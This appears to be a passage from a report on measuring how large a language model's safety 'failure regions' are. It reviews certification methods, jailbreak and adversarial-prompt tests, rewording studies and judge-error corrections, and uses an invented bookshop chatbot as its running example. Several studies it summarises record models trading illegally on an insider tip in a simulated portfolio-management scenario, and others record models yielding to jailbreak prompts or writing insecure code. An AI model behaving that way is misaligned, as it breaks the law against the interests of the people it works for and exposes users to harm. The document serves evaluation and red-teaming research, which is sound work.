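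Suppose that for one question to the bookshop chatbot, the safe responses found so far have a total probability of 55%, those that reveal the ending have 15%, and the rest are unresolved. The failure probability is then between 15% and 45%. These bounds prove that it is above a 10% threshold and below a 50% one, but it could be on either side of a 20% threshold.

Wadhwa and colleagues used a 10% threshold. One of their tests used 300 prompts that combined the openings of toxic texts with system prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards. They compared BEAVER with a method that samples responses and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones.

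| Model | BEAVER: above 10% / below / undecided | Sampling: above 10% / below / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 52 / 0 / 248 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 34 / 0 / 266 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 32 / 0 / 268 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 4 / 64 / 232 |

BEAVER is clearly the better way to get a proof, but an evaluator who accepts 95% confidence may not need one. For Gemma, at least 68% of responses were toxic on average, and BEAVER used about 595 steps per prompt. The same computation could generate about 18 full-length sampled responses. If 12 were toxic, a binomial interval would put the probability of a toxic response above 41%.

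BEAVER works only on short responses. Wadhwa and colleagues limited them to 16 or 32 tokens because the number of possible responses grows very quickly with length. A harmful answer from a chatbot can be hundreds of tokens long. The bounds also apply only to sampling at temperature 1. The method needs the model's token probabilities, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial products.

A model's answers need checking even when its reasoning looks safe. Wadhwa and colleagues also tested two models that reason in writing before they answer. When the code drafted during the reasoning was secure, BEAVER proved that the final answer still had more than a 10% chance of being insecure in 22% of such cases for one model and 49% for the other.

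### Proving that a rare failure exists

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, July 2026) presents a method that looks only for unsafe responses. It also explores a tree of possible responses, but it prefers branches where the model's internal activations resemble those that accompany harmful text. This preference is a guess about where to look, and the proof doesn't depend on it. The method adds up the exact probabilities of the unsafe responses it finds, and this sum can never exceed the true failure probability.

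For one request to Llama 3.2 3B, a search of 1,000 tokens proved a failure probability of at least 0.00004% at temperature 1. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no failures, so it could only place the probability between 0 and 5.2%. The search proves that the model can fail, but the probability remains uncertain by about five orders of magnitude. Some of the other bounds were as low as $10^{-34}$, which has no practical meaning.

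Wadhwa and colleagues object that a one-sided method can prove a model unsafe but never safe. They also report that their own version of the method proved fewer prompts risky than BEAVER did with the same budget. The search by Nazeri and colleagues has the benefit of returning the unsafe responses themselves, which developers can use in further training. The importance sampling of Angell and colleagues is more useful for estimating how often a rare failure occurs, because a proven minimum can be far below the true rate.

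### Certificates over a distribution of prompts

An evaluator can also extend a claim beyond one prompt by drawing prompts at random and putting a confidence interval around the result. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain et al., 2025) introduces a programming language for this purpose. The evaluator writes a program that generates prompts, Lumos draws independent samples from it, and a judge labels the model's responses. The program defines the neighbourhood exactly, so another evaluator can rerun it or change one part.

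In one test, Chaudhary and colleagues asked a small Qwen vision model whether a right turn was possible in simulated street scenes. Using 200 samples for each weather condition, they estimated with 95% confidence that the model gives the expected answer between 78% and 88% of the time in clear weather, and between 3% and 10% of the time in heavy rain.

Chaudhary and colleagues also combined Lumos with BEAVER to test whether models reveal private email addresses. Ten programs each added random adversarial text to a request for an address. For each program, they drew 50 prompts, used BEAVER to bound each prompt's failure probability, and calculated an interval for the average. Across the ten programs, the intervals averaged 10% to 61% for Llama 3.2 3B and 24% to 48% for Qwen 3 4B.

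When Chaudhary and colleagues instead sampled one response per prompt, the interval was 1% to 6% for both models. For Qwen, the two intervals don't overlap. The researchers explain that the sampled responses used the models' default settings, whereas BEAVER considers every response the model could give. The two certificates therefore describe different systems, and a company that deploys Qwen with the default settings would learn more about its product from the lower interval.

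The earlier examples with 200 rewordings showed that an average differs from a mass. Wadhwa and colleagues come closer to certifying a mass. They count the prompts that BEAVER proves are above the 10% threshold, then put a binomial interval around that share. For every model, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in their privacy test exceeded the threshold, with 95% confidence. This method avoids noisy estimates for individual prompts, because BEAVER never places a prompt above the threshold by chance.

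In a test of insecure code, BEAVER found that 103 of 300 prompts for Qwen3-4B were above the threshold, 54 were below and 143 were undecided. Because of the undecided prompts, the share of failing prompts in that sample could be anywhere from 34% to 82%.

### What the bookshop could claim

The table shows what each certificate would prove about the seed "How does the book end?" and whether it covers "What happens in the last chapter?", the wording that gets the model to reveal the ending 60% of the time.

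| Method | What the shop could claim | Does it cover the question about the last chapter? |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | A classifier gives the same label to every version made from listed synonyms | No |
| Hidden tokens | The voting system makes the same decision after any two tokens change | No |
| SmoothLLM | The voting system responds safely to the seed with a stated probability | No |
| BEAVER | The model's failure probability on the seed lies between two proven limits | No |
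| Lumos | The average failure rate over a program's prompts lies within an interval | Only if the program can write it, and then only as part of the average |

A radius of two tokens is too small to cover ordinary rewording. "Please tell me the ending" has five words, like the seed, but differs from it at every position. The same radius includes prompts that should get a different answer. "How does the book begin?" differs from the seed by one word, so a certificate that the system refuses every prompt within two tokens of the seed would also prove that it refuses this harmless question.

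Even when the radius is small, the proof covers every edit within it, including ones no tester would think of. This is valuable against attacks that depend on exact characters, but it doesn't help with customers who phrase the question in their own way.

Smoothing also certifies the voting system, not the bare model. This limit is reasonable for a hosted chatbot, because customers can only reach the whole system. The system needs more computation because it generates several responses to each message, though Robey and colleagues point out that their defence uses at most about 20 queries, while GCG needs about 256,000 to produce one attack. They also tried attacking the voting system directly and did no better than with attacks designed for the bare model. In one setting, smoothing lowered Llama 2's score on a test of everyday reasoning from 76.7% to 70.3%.

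If the developer releases the model's weights, anyone can run the model without the voting system, and the certificate no longer applies. Wadhwa and colleagues give this as a reason to verify the model itself.

A certificate over a distribution allows rare failures by design. If the shop proves that at least 99% of responses are safe, up to 10,000 in every million may still reveal the ending. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that some local failures are inevitable when the number of possible inputs is so large, so a statistical guarantee is the strongest available in practice. Their argument is good when the prompts resemble what customers actually write, but much weaker against an attacker, who can search for the prompts that fail and use them every time.

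A judge's mistakes also affect every certificate that relies on it. If a judge catches only 80% of unsafe responses, a proven limit of 1% means the true rate could be as high as 1.25%. False alarms matter more for very small bounds. In several of their experiments, Nazeri and colleagues counted a response as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms, so a warning that mentioned one of them would also be counted as harmful. With heavy SmoothLLM noise, models often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and some judges wrongly label such replies as successful attacks.

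Wadhwa and colleagues respond that ordinary benchmarks use the same judges, so unreliable judges would undermine all testing. Chaudhary and colleagues add that evaluators can replace the judge in Lumos when a better one appears. Both points are fair, but a mathematical proof can make a doubtful label look more certain than it is. In the driving test, Chaudhary and colleagues describe the Qwen model's answers in heavy rain as unsafe. In the example they print, the model advised against a right turn because visibility was poor. The 3% to 10% interval correctly measures how often the model gave the expected answer, but many drivers would call the advice in that example cautious rather than unsafe.

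## How large the measured regions are

Certificates cover neighbourhoods too small to include most ordinary rewordings, so evaluators learn about the size of failure regions mainly from sampling. Many studies report a spread, the difference between the highest and lowest failure rates among the versions tested. A spread shows how much wording can matter, but not the mass of a region. The most detailed work on a single failing seed concerns a fictional stock trader.

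### One insider-trading scenario, 36 versions

In November 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn published a test in which a language model manages a stock portfolio for a struggling company. A colleague passes on a tip about an unannounced merger. Trading on the tip would be illegal, but GPT-4 often did so. A program can detect the trade in the model's output, so judging errors matter less here than in most studies of harmful requests.

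Henselmans and Prinzhorn of the Aithos Foundation, a research group in Amsterdam, tested 36 versions of this scenario in *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior* (2025). Some versions changed only a name, such as the company's, the manager's or the stock's. Others changed the formatting, the names of the software tools, the wording, or everything at once. They ran each version 300 times at temperature 0.7 on seven models. Three models made no illegal trades on one version but traded illegally in between 70% and 88% of runs on another. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026), a later paper from the same group, gives the exact spreads.

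| Model | Spread across all versions |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.7 points |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 71.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.7 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 48.7 points |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-OSS 120B | 0 points |

Chance explains little of this, because the results differed by only 3 to 10 points when the researchers ran the unchanged scenario six times, with 300 responses each time. Three models never traded illegally, but with 300 responses per version, their probability of doing so on any one version could still be about 1%.

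Changes to wording and sentence structure had the largest effect, scoring above 0.53 on a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1. Changes to the company's name or the formatting scored 0.20 to 0.25, and changes to the other names scored 0.11 to 0.16. Libert and colleagues note that the effect tended to grow with the amount of text changed, so this ranking partly reflects the size of the edits. Some rewrites may also have changed the temptation slightly. In one published example, a stock that "will skyrocket" became one that "should jump significantly".

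The two accounts differ on how much the company name changes Llama's rate. Henselmans and Prinzhorn reported a range from 43% with "Meridian Partners" to 88% with "Phoenix Asset Management", while the later paper gives 0% as the lowest rate for a company name. The earlier range is more credible because the researchers listed the names and their rates. Even in that range, changing only the fictional employer's name shifts the rate by 45 points, which is a large effect.

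All four models that broke the law did so more often on the original scenario than on the average version. The researchers had expected the opposite, because developers might have trained newer models to refuse a well-known test.

### Two hundred rewordings in four lengths

The follow-up, the Aithos Foundation's *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, appeared in January 2026. The researchers wrote 200 rewordings of the scenario, 50 at each of four lengths: much shorter than the original, slightly shorter, slightly longer and much longer. They ran each one 100 times on eight models and found four patterns.

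| Model | Much shorter | Similar length | Original | Much longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Lower | Same as original | Same as similar lengths | Higher |
| Mistral, Mistral 3, Claude Haiku 3, Qwen 2 | Lower | High | High | Lower |
| Qwen 3 | About 0% | About 30% | About 31% | Very low |
| Llama 3.3 | About 1% | High but variable | Above 85% | High but variable |

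The researchers group Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 together as the fourth pattern, a narrow blind spot around the published wording. The label fits Qwen 3 better. For Llama 3.3, one passage reports rates near zero on the much longer versions, but two others describe high and variable rates. The high rates are more likely to be right, because the researchers also call this model's failure "one-sided". If so, Llama 3.3 is safe on short versions, unreliable on most of the others, and worst on the original.

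Qwen 3's region isn't a spike at a single wording either, since versions of similar length failed about as often as the original. The average of about 30% sets limits on the region's mass among those versions. If a share $s$ of them exceeds the failure threshold $\tau$, the average $m$ can be at most $s + (1-s)\tau$, which gives

$$s \ge \frac{m - \tau}{1 - \tau}$$

At a threshold of 10%, at least 22% of the similar-length versions must therefore be failing, and possibly all of them. At a threshold of 50%, the share could be from 0% to 60%. The researchers ran each version 100 times and plotted the individual rates, so they could calculate the exact share from their data, but they don't report it for any threshold.

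Claude Sonnet 4 produced no violations on any of the 200 rewordings. With 95% confidence, fewer than 1.5% of rewordings drawn in the same way would make it fail reliably. This is strong evidence about one scenario, but it is not enough to support the foundation's conclusion that the model has learned the underlying rule.

### Whether publication created the weak spot

The Aithos Foundation suggests that the published scenario entered the training data of Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 and made them more likely to imitate the behaviour it describes. Both models' training data extends past the publication date, which is consistent with this explanation. The publication included a canary string, a marker that helps developers exclude a document from training, but a developer may miss it, and copies of the text may lack it.

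The experiment gives little support for this explanation. Claude Haiku 3, whose training data ends before publication, also failed most often near the published wording. The researchers suggest that the scenario's length, structure and framing happen to be good at drawing out the behaviour. The same could be true for the newer models, and then publication would not be needed to explain their results, except perhaps the height of the peak.

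The selection effect that comes with any failing seed could also produce the pattern. Researchers usually publish a scenario because it works, and this one worked on GPT-4, so most rewordings will probably cause failures less often, whatever happens after publication. The selection used a different model, but prompts that mislead one model often mislead others.

Another difficulty is that exposure could either raise or lower a model's violation rate. Libert and colleagues acknowledge that the three models with no violations may have learned to recognise the published scenario and refuse it. An explanation that fits both 85% and 0% predicts very little unless it also specifies which models should have high rates and which should have low ones.

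The evidence is clearer that recognising a scenario can make a model more cautious. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) tested trading decisions after a false news post from a 2013 hack. Gemini 3.5 Flash sold its shares in 28% of decisions when the post had its original wording, and in 96% with one name changed. In 98 of the 116 replies to the original where it didn't sell, Gemini named the hack or called the post a hoax. The Aithos write-ups report no comparable sign that Llama 3.3 or Qwen 3 recognised the insider-trading scenario.

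The published wording may not be the worst one. In the November experiment, Llama 3.3 traded illegally 77% of the time with the original company name and 88% of the time with a previously unseen version that used "Phoenix Asset Management". The original's rate was above 85% in January, so the two versions may be equally bad.

Length is a further problem because it varies with content. The scenario depends on details such as the company's troubles, the colleague's tip and the manager's disapproval. A much shorter version has to compress or drop some of them, and Scheurer and colleagues found that changing the pressure on the model or the risk of being caught changes how often it breaks the law. The 1% rate on short versions may therefore be low because they give Llama 3.3 less reason to break the law. Readers can't check this because the foundation withholds the rewordings to keep them out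 of training data.

Large swings also occur on scenarios that had not been published before. Libert and colleagues wrote three new ones, about a chemical leak, a sale to a confused elderly customer and a question about a financial company's data policy. They tested nine models on five paraphrases of each scenario at five levels of stakes, running each combination 100 times. At one level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same action 99 percentage points more often under one paraphrase than under another. GPT-5.4's largest spread was 97 points, and that of Mistral Large, the steadiest model, was 46. Chance alone would typically produce a spread of about 12 points at any one level.

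This comes closest to an unpublished control, but it isn't matched. Both actions in each scenario are defensible, so the spreads measure inconsistency rather than unsafe behaviour. The researchers also didn't test whether the first version they wrote was a peak. Still, the results weaken the case for treating steady refusal on the trading scenario as a general trait, since newer Claude and GPT models were among the least stable on the new scenarios.

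### An experiment that would decide it

A convincing test would control what enters the training data. Researchers could write pairs of scenarios that match in length, structure and initial failure rate, then choose one of each pair at random and add it to the further training of an open model. They would keep the other secret. Both scenarios would need rewordings of the same length as the original that preserve every detail of the temptation. The effect of exposure would then be

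$$\Delta = \left[p(\text{seed}) - \bar{p}(\text{rewordings})\right]_{\text{trained on}} - \left[p(\text{seed}) - \bar{p}(\text{rewordings})\right]_{\text{kept secret}}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average failure probability of the rewordings. If publication creates weak spots, $\Delta$ should be positive. If the peak comes from selection or from the scenario's framing, it should appear equally in both halves of a pair, and $\Delta$ should be near zero. A negative value would mean that exposure teaches caution.

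One pair would not be enough, because two scenarios can differ for many reasons. If there were no real effect, the scenario in the training data would have the larger peak in 15 or more of 20 pairs only about 2% of the time. The researchers should also vary what they add to the training data, since a scenario on its own might have a different effect from a paper that describes a model breaking the law.

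An easier version would compare existing models from before and after publication on several published scenarios and on unpublished ones chosen in the same way. The evidence would be weaker, because newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides their exposure to one text.

### Switching parts of a prompt on and off

*A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (Machado, Macedo and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the effect of a prompt change depends on how developers trained the model. The study used 520 harmful requests and seven open models with at most 8 billion parameters. Three models had learned from example responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). Two had also learned directly from preferences between pairs of responses (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). The other two were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model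 learns from a reward based on people's ratings.

The researchers added or removed three parts of the prompt: a system message asking for harmless behaviour, a fixed instruction about the form of the answer, and one of four attacks, three of them already known. A judge model scored each response from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as a success for the attacker. Adding or removing these parts changes a prompt much more than rewording it does, so the results describe sensitivity to a prompt's components, not the size of a region around each request.

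With one of the attacks, fewer than 1% of requests succeeded against each model without the answer instruction. Adding the instruction raised the rates to 96%, 85% and 8% for the SFT models, 12% and 8% for the DPO models, and 23% and 2% for the RLHF models. Removing the safety message changed the rates by at most nine percentage points. In one comparison, an attack lowered the success rate against Vicuna, an SFT model, from 57% to 8%.

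Machado and colleagues found the RLHF models the least variable, though they caution that this may not hold for other prompt changes. Their evidence that RLHF models vary less than DPO models is weak. In the results above, one RLHF model changed more than either DPO model. The evidence for large changes in DPO models comes mostly from another attack, for which the paper lists success rates of both 34% and 85% for the same model and set-up.

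The high variability of two of the SFT models is better supported. The DPO version of Zephyr is the SFT version with further training, which makes comparing the two especially useful. With the same attack and answer instruction, 12% of requests succeeded against the DPO version and 96% against the SFT version. Most of the other models also differ in their original training, so comparing seven models can't isolate the effect of the training method.

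### One wrong letter in a coding prompt

*Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy, 2026) uses the smallest edits in this literature. The prompts are harmless requests for code, and a failure is a program that doesn't work or has a security flaw. A benchmark supplied 108 tasks in five programming languages, each with separate tests of whether the code works and whether it is secure.

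The researchers made 18 separate edits at every token of each prompt. Six changed one character, six changed three characters, and six replaced the whole token with a similar one. The prompts average 100 to 146 tokens, so each has roughly 1,800 to 2,600 edited versions. The researchers ran each version once at temperature 0 on the three main models, CodeLlama 70B, Qwen3-Coder 30B and DeepSeek-Coder 33B. When they repeated the unedited prompts three times, test results varied in only 2 of 324 cases, so chance explains few of the changes in results.

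Changing one character in a prompt was sometimes enough to make the generated code insecure. In a request for a program that unpacks an archive, replacing the comma after "otherwise" with a "V" made DeepSeek-Coder leave out a check that stops the program from writing files outside the chosen folder, though the code still ran.

At most of the positions where edits had any effect, only a few of the 18 edits changed the outcome, so the failures were scattered. At a few positions, such as the sample inputs and outputs in some prompts, nearly every edit mattered. Damage was most common in the middle of the prompt. Edits also repaired some insecure or broken code, but they did more harm than good overall.

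Even on unedited prompts, the three models wrote code that was both working and secure only 39% to 56% of the time in Python and 10% to 33% in C. Many of the failures after an edit were broken programs rather than new security flaws, so Sternfeld and colleagues separately counted the cases where the code worked as before and only its security changed. These were rarer, but they occurred in all three models.

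The study also shows that the ranking of the five languages depends on the cut-off for counting a task as affected. Python has the most affected tasks if one effective edit is enough, but the fewest if the cut-off is 50 edits, or about 2.5% of a typical Python neighbourhood. At the lower cut-off, Go has fewer affected tasks than Python, but the regions around them are larger.

A further test at temperature 0.8, with ten responses per version and a statistical correction for the number of comparisons, found similar numbers of affected tasks. Larger models weren't necessarily safer, as gpt-oss 120B was more fragile than Qwen2.5-Coder 3B.

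### The measured sizes compared

The table brings these results together with earlier ones. The row for Addepalli and colleagues uses their plain paraphrases.

| Study | Neighbourhood | What counts as failing | Models | Mass or spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henselmans and Prinzhorn | 36 versions of one trading scenario | Illegal trade, no threshold | 7 | Spread of 0 points for three models, 49 to 89 for four |
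| Aithos Foundation | 200 rewordings in four lengths | Illegal trade, no threshold | 8 | Llama 3.3: about 1% on much shorter versions, above 85% on the original |
| Libert and colleagues | 5 paraphrases of each of 3 dilemmas | Neither action is wrong | 9 | Largest spread of 46 to 99 points |
| Machado and colleagues | One part of the prompt added or removed | Judge score of 3 or more out of 5 | 7 | Change of 2 to 96 points with one attack |
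| Sternfeld and colleagues | About 2,000 tiny edits per prompt | Code fails a test at temperature 0 | 3 | At most affected positions, a few of 18 edits |
| Addepalli and colleagues | About 1,000 paraphrases per request | One unsafe response at temperature 0 | GPT-4o | Mass of at least 1% for 38% of requests, at least 10% for 6% |
| Angell and colleagues | 25 rewordings per request | Worst rewording | 3 | Failure probability up by several orders of magnitude |
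| Munshi and colleagues | Grid of prompt styles | Best score in a cell above 0.5 | 3 | 94%, 64% and 0% of explored cells |
| Kumarappan and Mehrotra | Random character changes to attack strings | Attack still succeeds | Llama 2 | 1.3% after 20 scattered changes |

Only the row for Addepalli and colleagues gives a mass in the strict sense, as the share of sampled rewordings that fail. That share is based on one response per rewording, which is reasonable at temperature 0. The share of explored cells on a style map is not a mass, and neither is a success rate averaged over many attack strings.

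The spreads can't be ranked against each other either. Like the worst case, a spread tends to grow with the number of versions tested, so 89 points across 36 versions indicates a very different degree of instability from 99 points across five. A spread of 89 points could mean that one version in 36 is unusually dangerous, that one is unusually safe, or that the versions are split evenly between dangerous and safe.

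### Why there is no typical size

The most obvious difference in region size is between models. On the same 200 rewordings, Claude Sonnet 4 had no measurable region, while Llama 3.3 failed on a large part of the neighbourhood.

The sampler can matter just as much. If a program writes only rewordings about as long as the trading scenario, Qwen 3 fails about 30% of the time. If it draws equally from all four length classes, the same model's average falls to roughly 15%. A sampler that alters the request can remove nearly all the refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) took 265 requests for usable harmful content that models had refused and rewrote each to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests in all four trials. As with other softened requests, these answers don't count as failures around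 the original.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, tested the sampler's effect. They drew prompts from distributions built from different models' token embeddings, then estimated how often each tested model would produce extremely long or repetitive output. The estimates varied substantially with both the tested model and the prompt distribution. The researchers describe them as measurements for comparing models under the same conditions, not as predictions of how often users will see the behaviour. These outputs are wasteful rather than harmful, but the same dependence would affect any estimate of mass.

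Whether a prompt falls inside the failure region depends on both the failure threshold and the temperature. Libert and colleagues report that DeepSeek V3.1 traded illegally on the seed scenario 5.3% of the time at temperature 0 and 53.3% of the time at 0.6. With a threshold of 10%, the seed is outside the failure region at temperature 0 and inside it at 0.6.

Results also go out of date quickly. The newest models in the table, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, already have successors, and Claude Sonnet 4's lack of failures on one scenario didn't predict how its successor would handle other scenarios. Developers have begun to publish some relevant evidence. In a 2026 report on misbehaviour in simulated deployments, Anthropic presents variants of some failing scenarios alongside the originals, with rough estimates of how often the behaviour occurs. This helps readers see whether a failure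 persists when details change, but they can't tell from a few selected variants what share of the neighbourhood fails.

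## How to report a failure region

The measured sizes in the previous section are hard to compare because each study chose its own neighbourhood, threshold and way of counting. If evaluators state these choices, readers can interpret the figures and other teams can repeat the test.

### A specimen report

The table is a report on an invented test of the bookshop chatbot. All its numbers are fictional.

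| Item | Specimen entry | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | "How does the book end?", which failed in 4 of 200 responses | Shows where the neighbourhood is and whether its starting point normally fails |
| System | Bookshop assistant 2.3, output filter on, 3 to 5 March | Another version, or the model without its filter, may behave differently |
| Generator | 460 separate draws from a named language model; version and instructions attached | The mass is a share of what this program writes |
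| Meaning filter | Two people removed 60 wordings that did not ask for the ending | Softened requests distort the failure rate |
| Numbers | 400 wordings (371 distinct, repeats counted), 50 responses each | Extra responses can't make up for too few wordings |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 1.0, at most 300 tokens | Failure probabilities change with the settings |
| Judge | Named model and instructions; caught 190 of 200 human-labelled failures and wrongly flagged 5 of 1,000 safe responses | False flags can outnumber real failures when failures are rare |
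| Failure threshold | 20%, fixed before the test; a wording fails if more than 10 of its 50 responses are unsafe | The mass depends on it |
| Mass | 8.0% (32 of 400 wordings), 95% interval 5.5% to 11.1% | Gives the size of the problem and its uncertainty |
| Average failure rate | 6.9% as judged, 6.8% after correcting for judge errors | Includes failures below the threshold |
| Failure rate by distance | 1 to 2 word edits: 2% (0 of 60 wordings above the threshold); 3 to 5: 4% (6 of 180); 6 or more: 12% (26 of 160) | Shows whether failures lie near the seed or far from it |
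| Worst case | 84% on 200 new responses, for the worst of 400 wordings | The worst case grows with the number of tries |
| Not searched | Other languages, typing errors, longer conversations, deliberate attacks | A reader might otherwise assume these are safe |

Readers can use the failure rates by distance to estimate the average for a different mix of wordings. The average of 6.9% depends partly on the generator, which put 85% of its wordings three or more edits from the seed. If half of customers' real questions are within two edits of the seed, 30% are in the middle band and 20% are further away, the expected failure rate for customers is 4.6%.

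An attached file with one row per wording would be even more useful. Each row would give the wording's distance from the seed and its number of unsafe responses, so anyone could calculate the mass at any threshold without seeing the prompts. A draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already suggests reporting results for individual test items alongside averages, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

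Evaluators should fix the threshold in advance so that they can't choose one that gives the mass they want. Some wordings will still be close to the threshold. A wording with a true failure rate of 15% has about a 12% chance of producing more than 10 unsafe responses out of 50, and would then count towards the mass.

A model's name isn't enough to identify the system. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, explains that companies hosting the same model can deliver materially different capabilities, for example because some store its weights at lower precision. The network, a group of government evaluators that includes the US, the UK and the EU, advises recording the provider, the model version, the code version and whether safeguards were on. It also advises keeping complete logs of the model's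 responses and the judge's verdicts. With those logs, someone who doubts the judge can apply a better one to the same responses.

### Correcting for judge errors

An evaluator can calculate how far judge errors distort a failure rate. Let $\pi$ be the true failure rate, $s$ the share of unsafe responses that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. The judge will report a failure rate of

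$$r = s\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

Suppose the true failure rate is 1%, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of safe responses. The real failures add 0.9 percentage points to the reported rate, and the false flags add 1.98. The reported rate is therefore 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate, and about two-thirds of the flags are false. If the true rate were 30%, the reported rate would be 28.4% with the same judge, and only about one flag in 20 would be false.

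An evaluator who knows $s$ and $f$ can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$\pi = \frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

In the example, this gives $(0.0288 - 0.02)/(0.90 - 0.02) = 0.01$, the correct answer. But the result is very sensitive to $f$. If the evaluator believes the judge wrongly flags 2.5% of safe responses instead of 2%, the corrected rate falls from 1% to 0.4%. Suppose people label 500 safe responses and find that the judge wrongly flagged ten of them. The true value of $f$ could then be from about 1% to 3.7%, and the corrected failure rate from zero to about 2.2%.

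Checking the flags is often a better use of people's time. If the judge flags 288 of 10,000 responses, people can read all 288 and will find about 90 real failures. If they also read 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged responses and find no failures, then with 95% confidence at most about 0.3% of the unflagged responses are unsafe. The failure rate in these 10,000 responses is therefore between 0.9% and about 1.2%. The evaluator needs both checks because reading only the flagged responses can't show how many failures the judge missed.

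The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends comparing judges with human labels on a representative sample, and suggests a technique called prediction-powered inference. The judge labels all $N$ responses, people label a random $n$ of them, and the evaluator adds the average difference between the two to the judge's overall rate:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(H_j - J_j\right)$$

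Here $J$ is the judge's label and $H$ is the human label, with 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. If the judge flags 2.9% of all responses as unsafe, and its rate in the human-labelled sample is 1.9 points higher than the human rate, the estimated unsafe rate is 1.0%.

This method helps only if the judge is accurate enough. The judge in the example disagrees with people on about 2.1% of responses, which is more than the 1% that are failures. With 2,000 human labels, the combined estimate has a standard error of about 0.3 points, while the human labels alone would give 0.2, so the evaluator would do better to ignore this judge or give its labels less weight. The specimen's judge disagrees with people on only about 0.8% of responses, while 6.8% are failures, so combining its labels with human labels would greatly reduce the number of human labels needed.

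All these corrections apply to an average failure rate. The mass raises a different problem, because a judge can repeat the same mistake on one wording. If false flags occur independently 2% of the time, a wording that never fails will almost never receive more than 10 false flags out of 50. But if one wording leads the chatbot to explain why it won't reveal the ending, and the judge mistakes that explanation for a spoiler, all 50 responses may get false flags, and the report would show a deep failure that doesn't exist. People should therefore read some responses to every wording above the threshold (32 wordings in the specimen).

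### Matching the claim to the evidence

Three claims about failures sound similar but need very different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "A failure exists" | One unsafe response, confirmed by a person, with the prompt and settings | How often it happens, and whether similar prompts fail |
| "Failures are this common under this sampler" | Random draws from a fixed generator, with an interval | How common they are under another sampler, and which untested wordings fail |
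| "No failure exists within this radius" | A proof covering every prompt within the radius, or a reliable test of each one | Everything outside the radius |

A deliberate search for failures supports only the first claim, however many it finds, because it doesn't draw prompts at random. The specimen supports the first two claims but not the third. None of the 60 wordings drawn at random within two edits of the seed exceeded the threshold. This shows only, with 95% confidence, that less than about 5% of the wordings the generator would write at that distance are failing, so an untested wording could still fail every time.

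The third claim also needs a threshold, because almost every prompt has some chance of producing an unsafe response. For example, a certificate could support the claim that no prompt within two edits fails more than 20% of the time.

Comparisons between models need the same generator, meaning filter, judge and threshold for each model.

### Showing that a fix works

Suppose the bookshop trains its chatbot to refuse the 32 failing wordings, and the new version refuses all of them. This doesn't show whether the training changed how the chatbot responds to other wordings, so the evaluator needs to test new ones.

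The evaluator draws 400 new rewordings from the same generator, and 24 of them fail. The estimated mass has fallen from 8% to 6%, but the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 5.5 points to a rise of 1.5, so the training may have had no effect on the rest of the region. Showing with 95% confidence that the mass is now below 1% would again take 299 rewordings with no failures.

Fresh rewordings also avoid the selection effect described earlier, since some of the 32 wordings may have crossed the threshold by luck.

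A thorough retest needs two more sets of prompts. Rewordings from a second generator would show whether the chatbot has only learned to recognise the first generator's style. Harmless prompts similar to the unsafe ones, such as "How does the book begin?", would show whether it now refuses those too.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has a similar rule for evaluators who adjust prompts and settings to get the best performance from a model. It advises using two to five items for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final result, and calls mixing tuning data with reported data one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The exact shares matter less than keeping the sets separate. A held-out set also becomes part of the tuning if the developer sees the results, retrains the model and tests it on the same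 set again.

Developers who sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for the most advanced AI models (European Commission, 2025) agree to describe the limits of their safety measures. The code's example of such a limit is that training a model on instances of bad behaviour may make future instances harder to identify. This applies to a model that has learned only the reported wordings, because the prompts most likely to reveal the problem no longer do so.

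### How much to publish

Publishing every prompt makes a result much easier to check. Other teams can repeat the test on new models, and readers can judge whether the rewordings really make the same request. Nobody outside the Aithos Foundation can do either for its 200 versions of the insider-trading scenario. Complete transcripts can also reveal problems that are missing from the summary scores. The Princeton researchers read the transcripts from a test of customer-service agents and found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

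One argument against publication is misuse, but its strength depends on the seed. The trading scenario gives a criminal nothing useful, because the harm consists of what the model does in a simulation. But anyone who finds a list of wordings that reliably produce dangerous instructions from a widely used model could use it to get those instructions.

The other argument is that published prompts can enter training data. A model trained on a test may score better on it than on new material, and the Aithos Foundation suspects that such training can also make a model worse. Its evidence for this is weak, as the previous section explained, but either effect would make the published prompts a poor guide to the rest of the neighbourhood. The foundation recommends excluding these prompts from training wherever possible and testing with families of paraphrases and held-out material.

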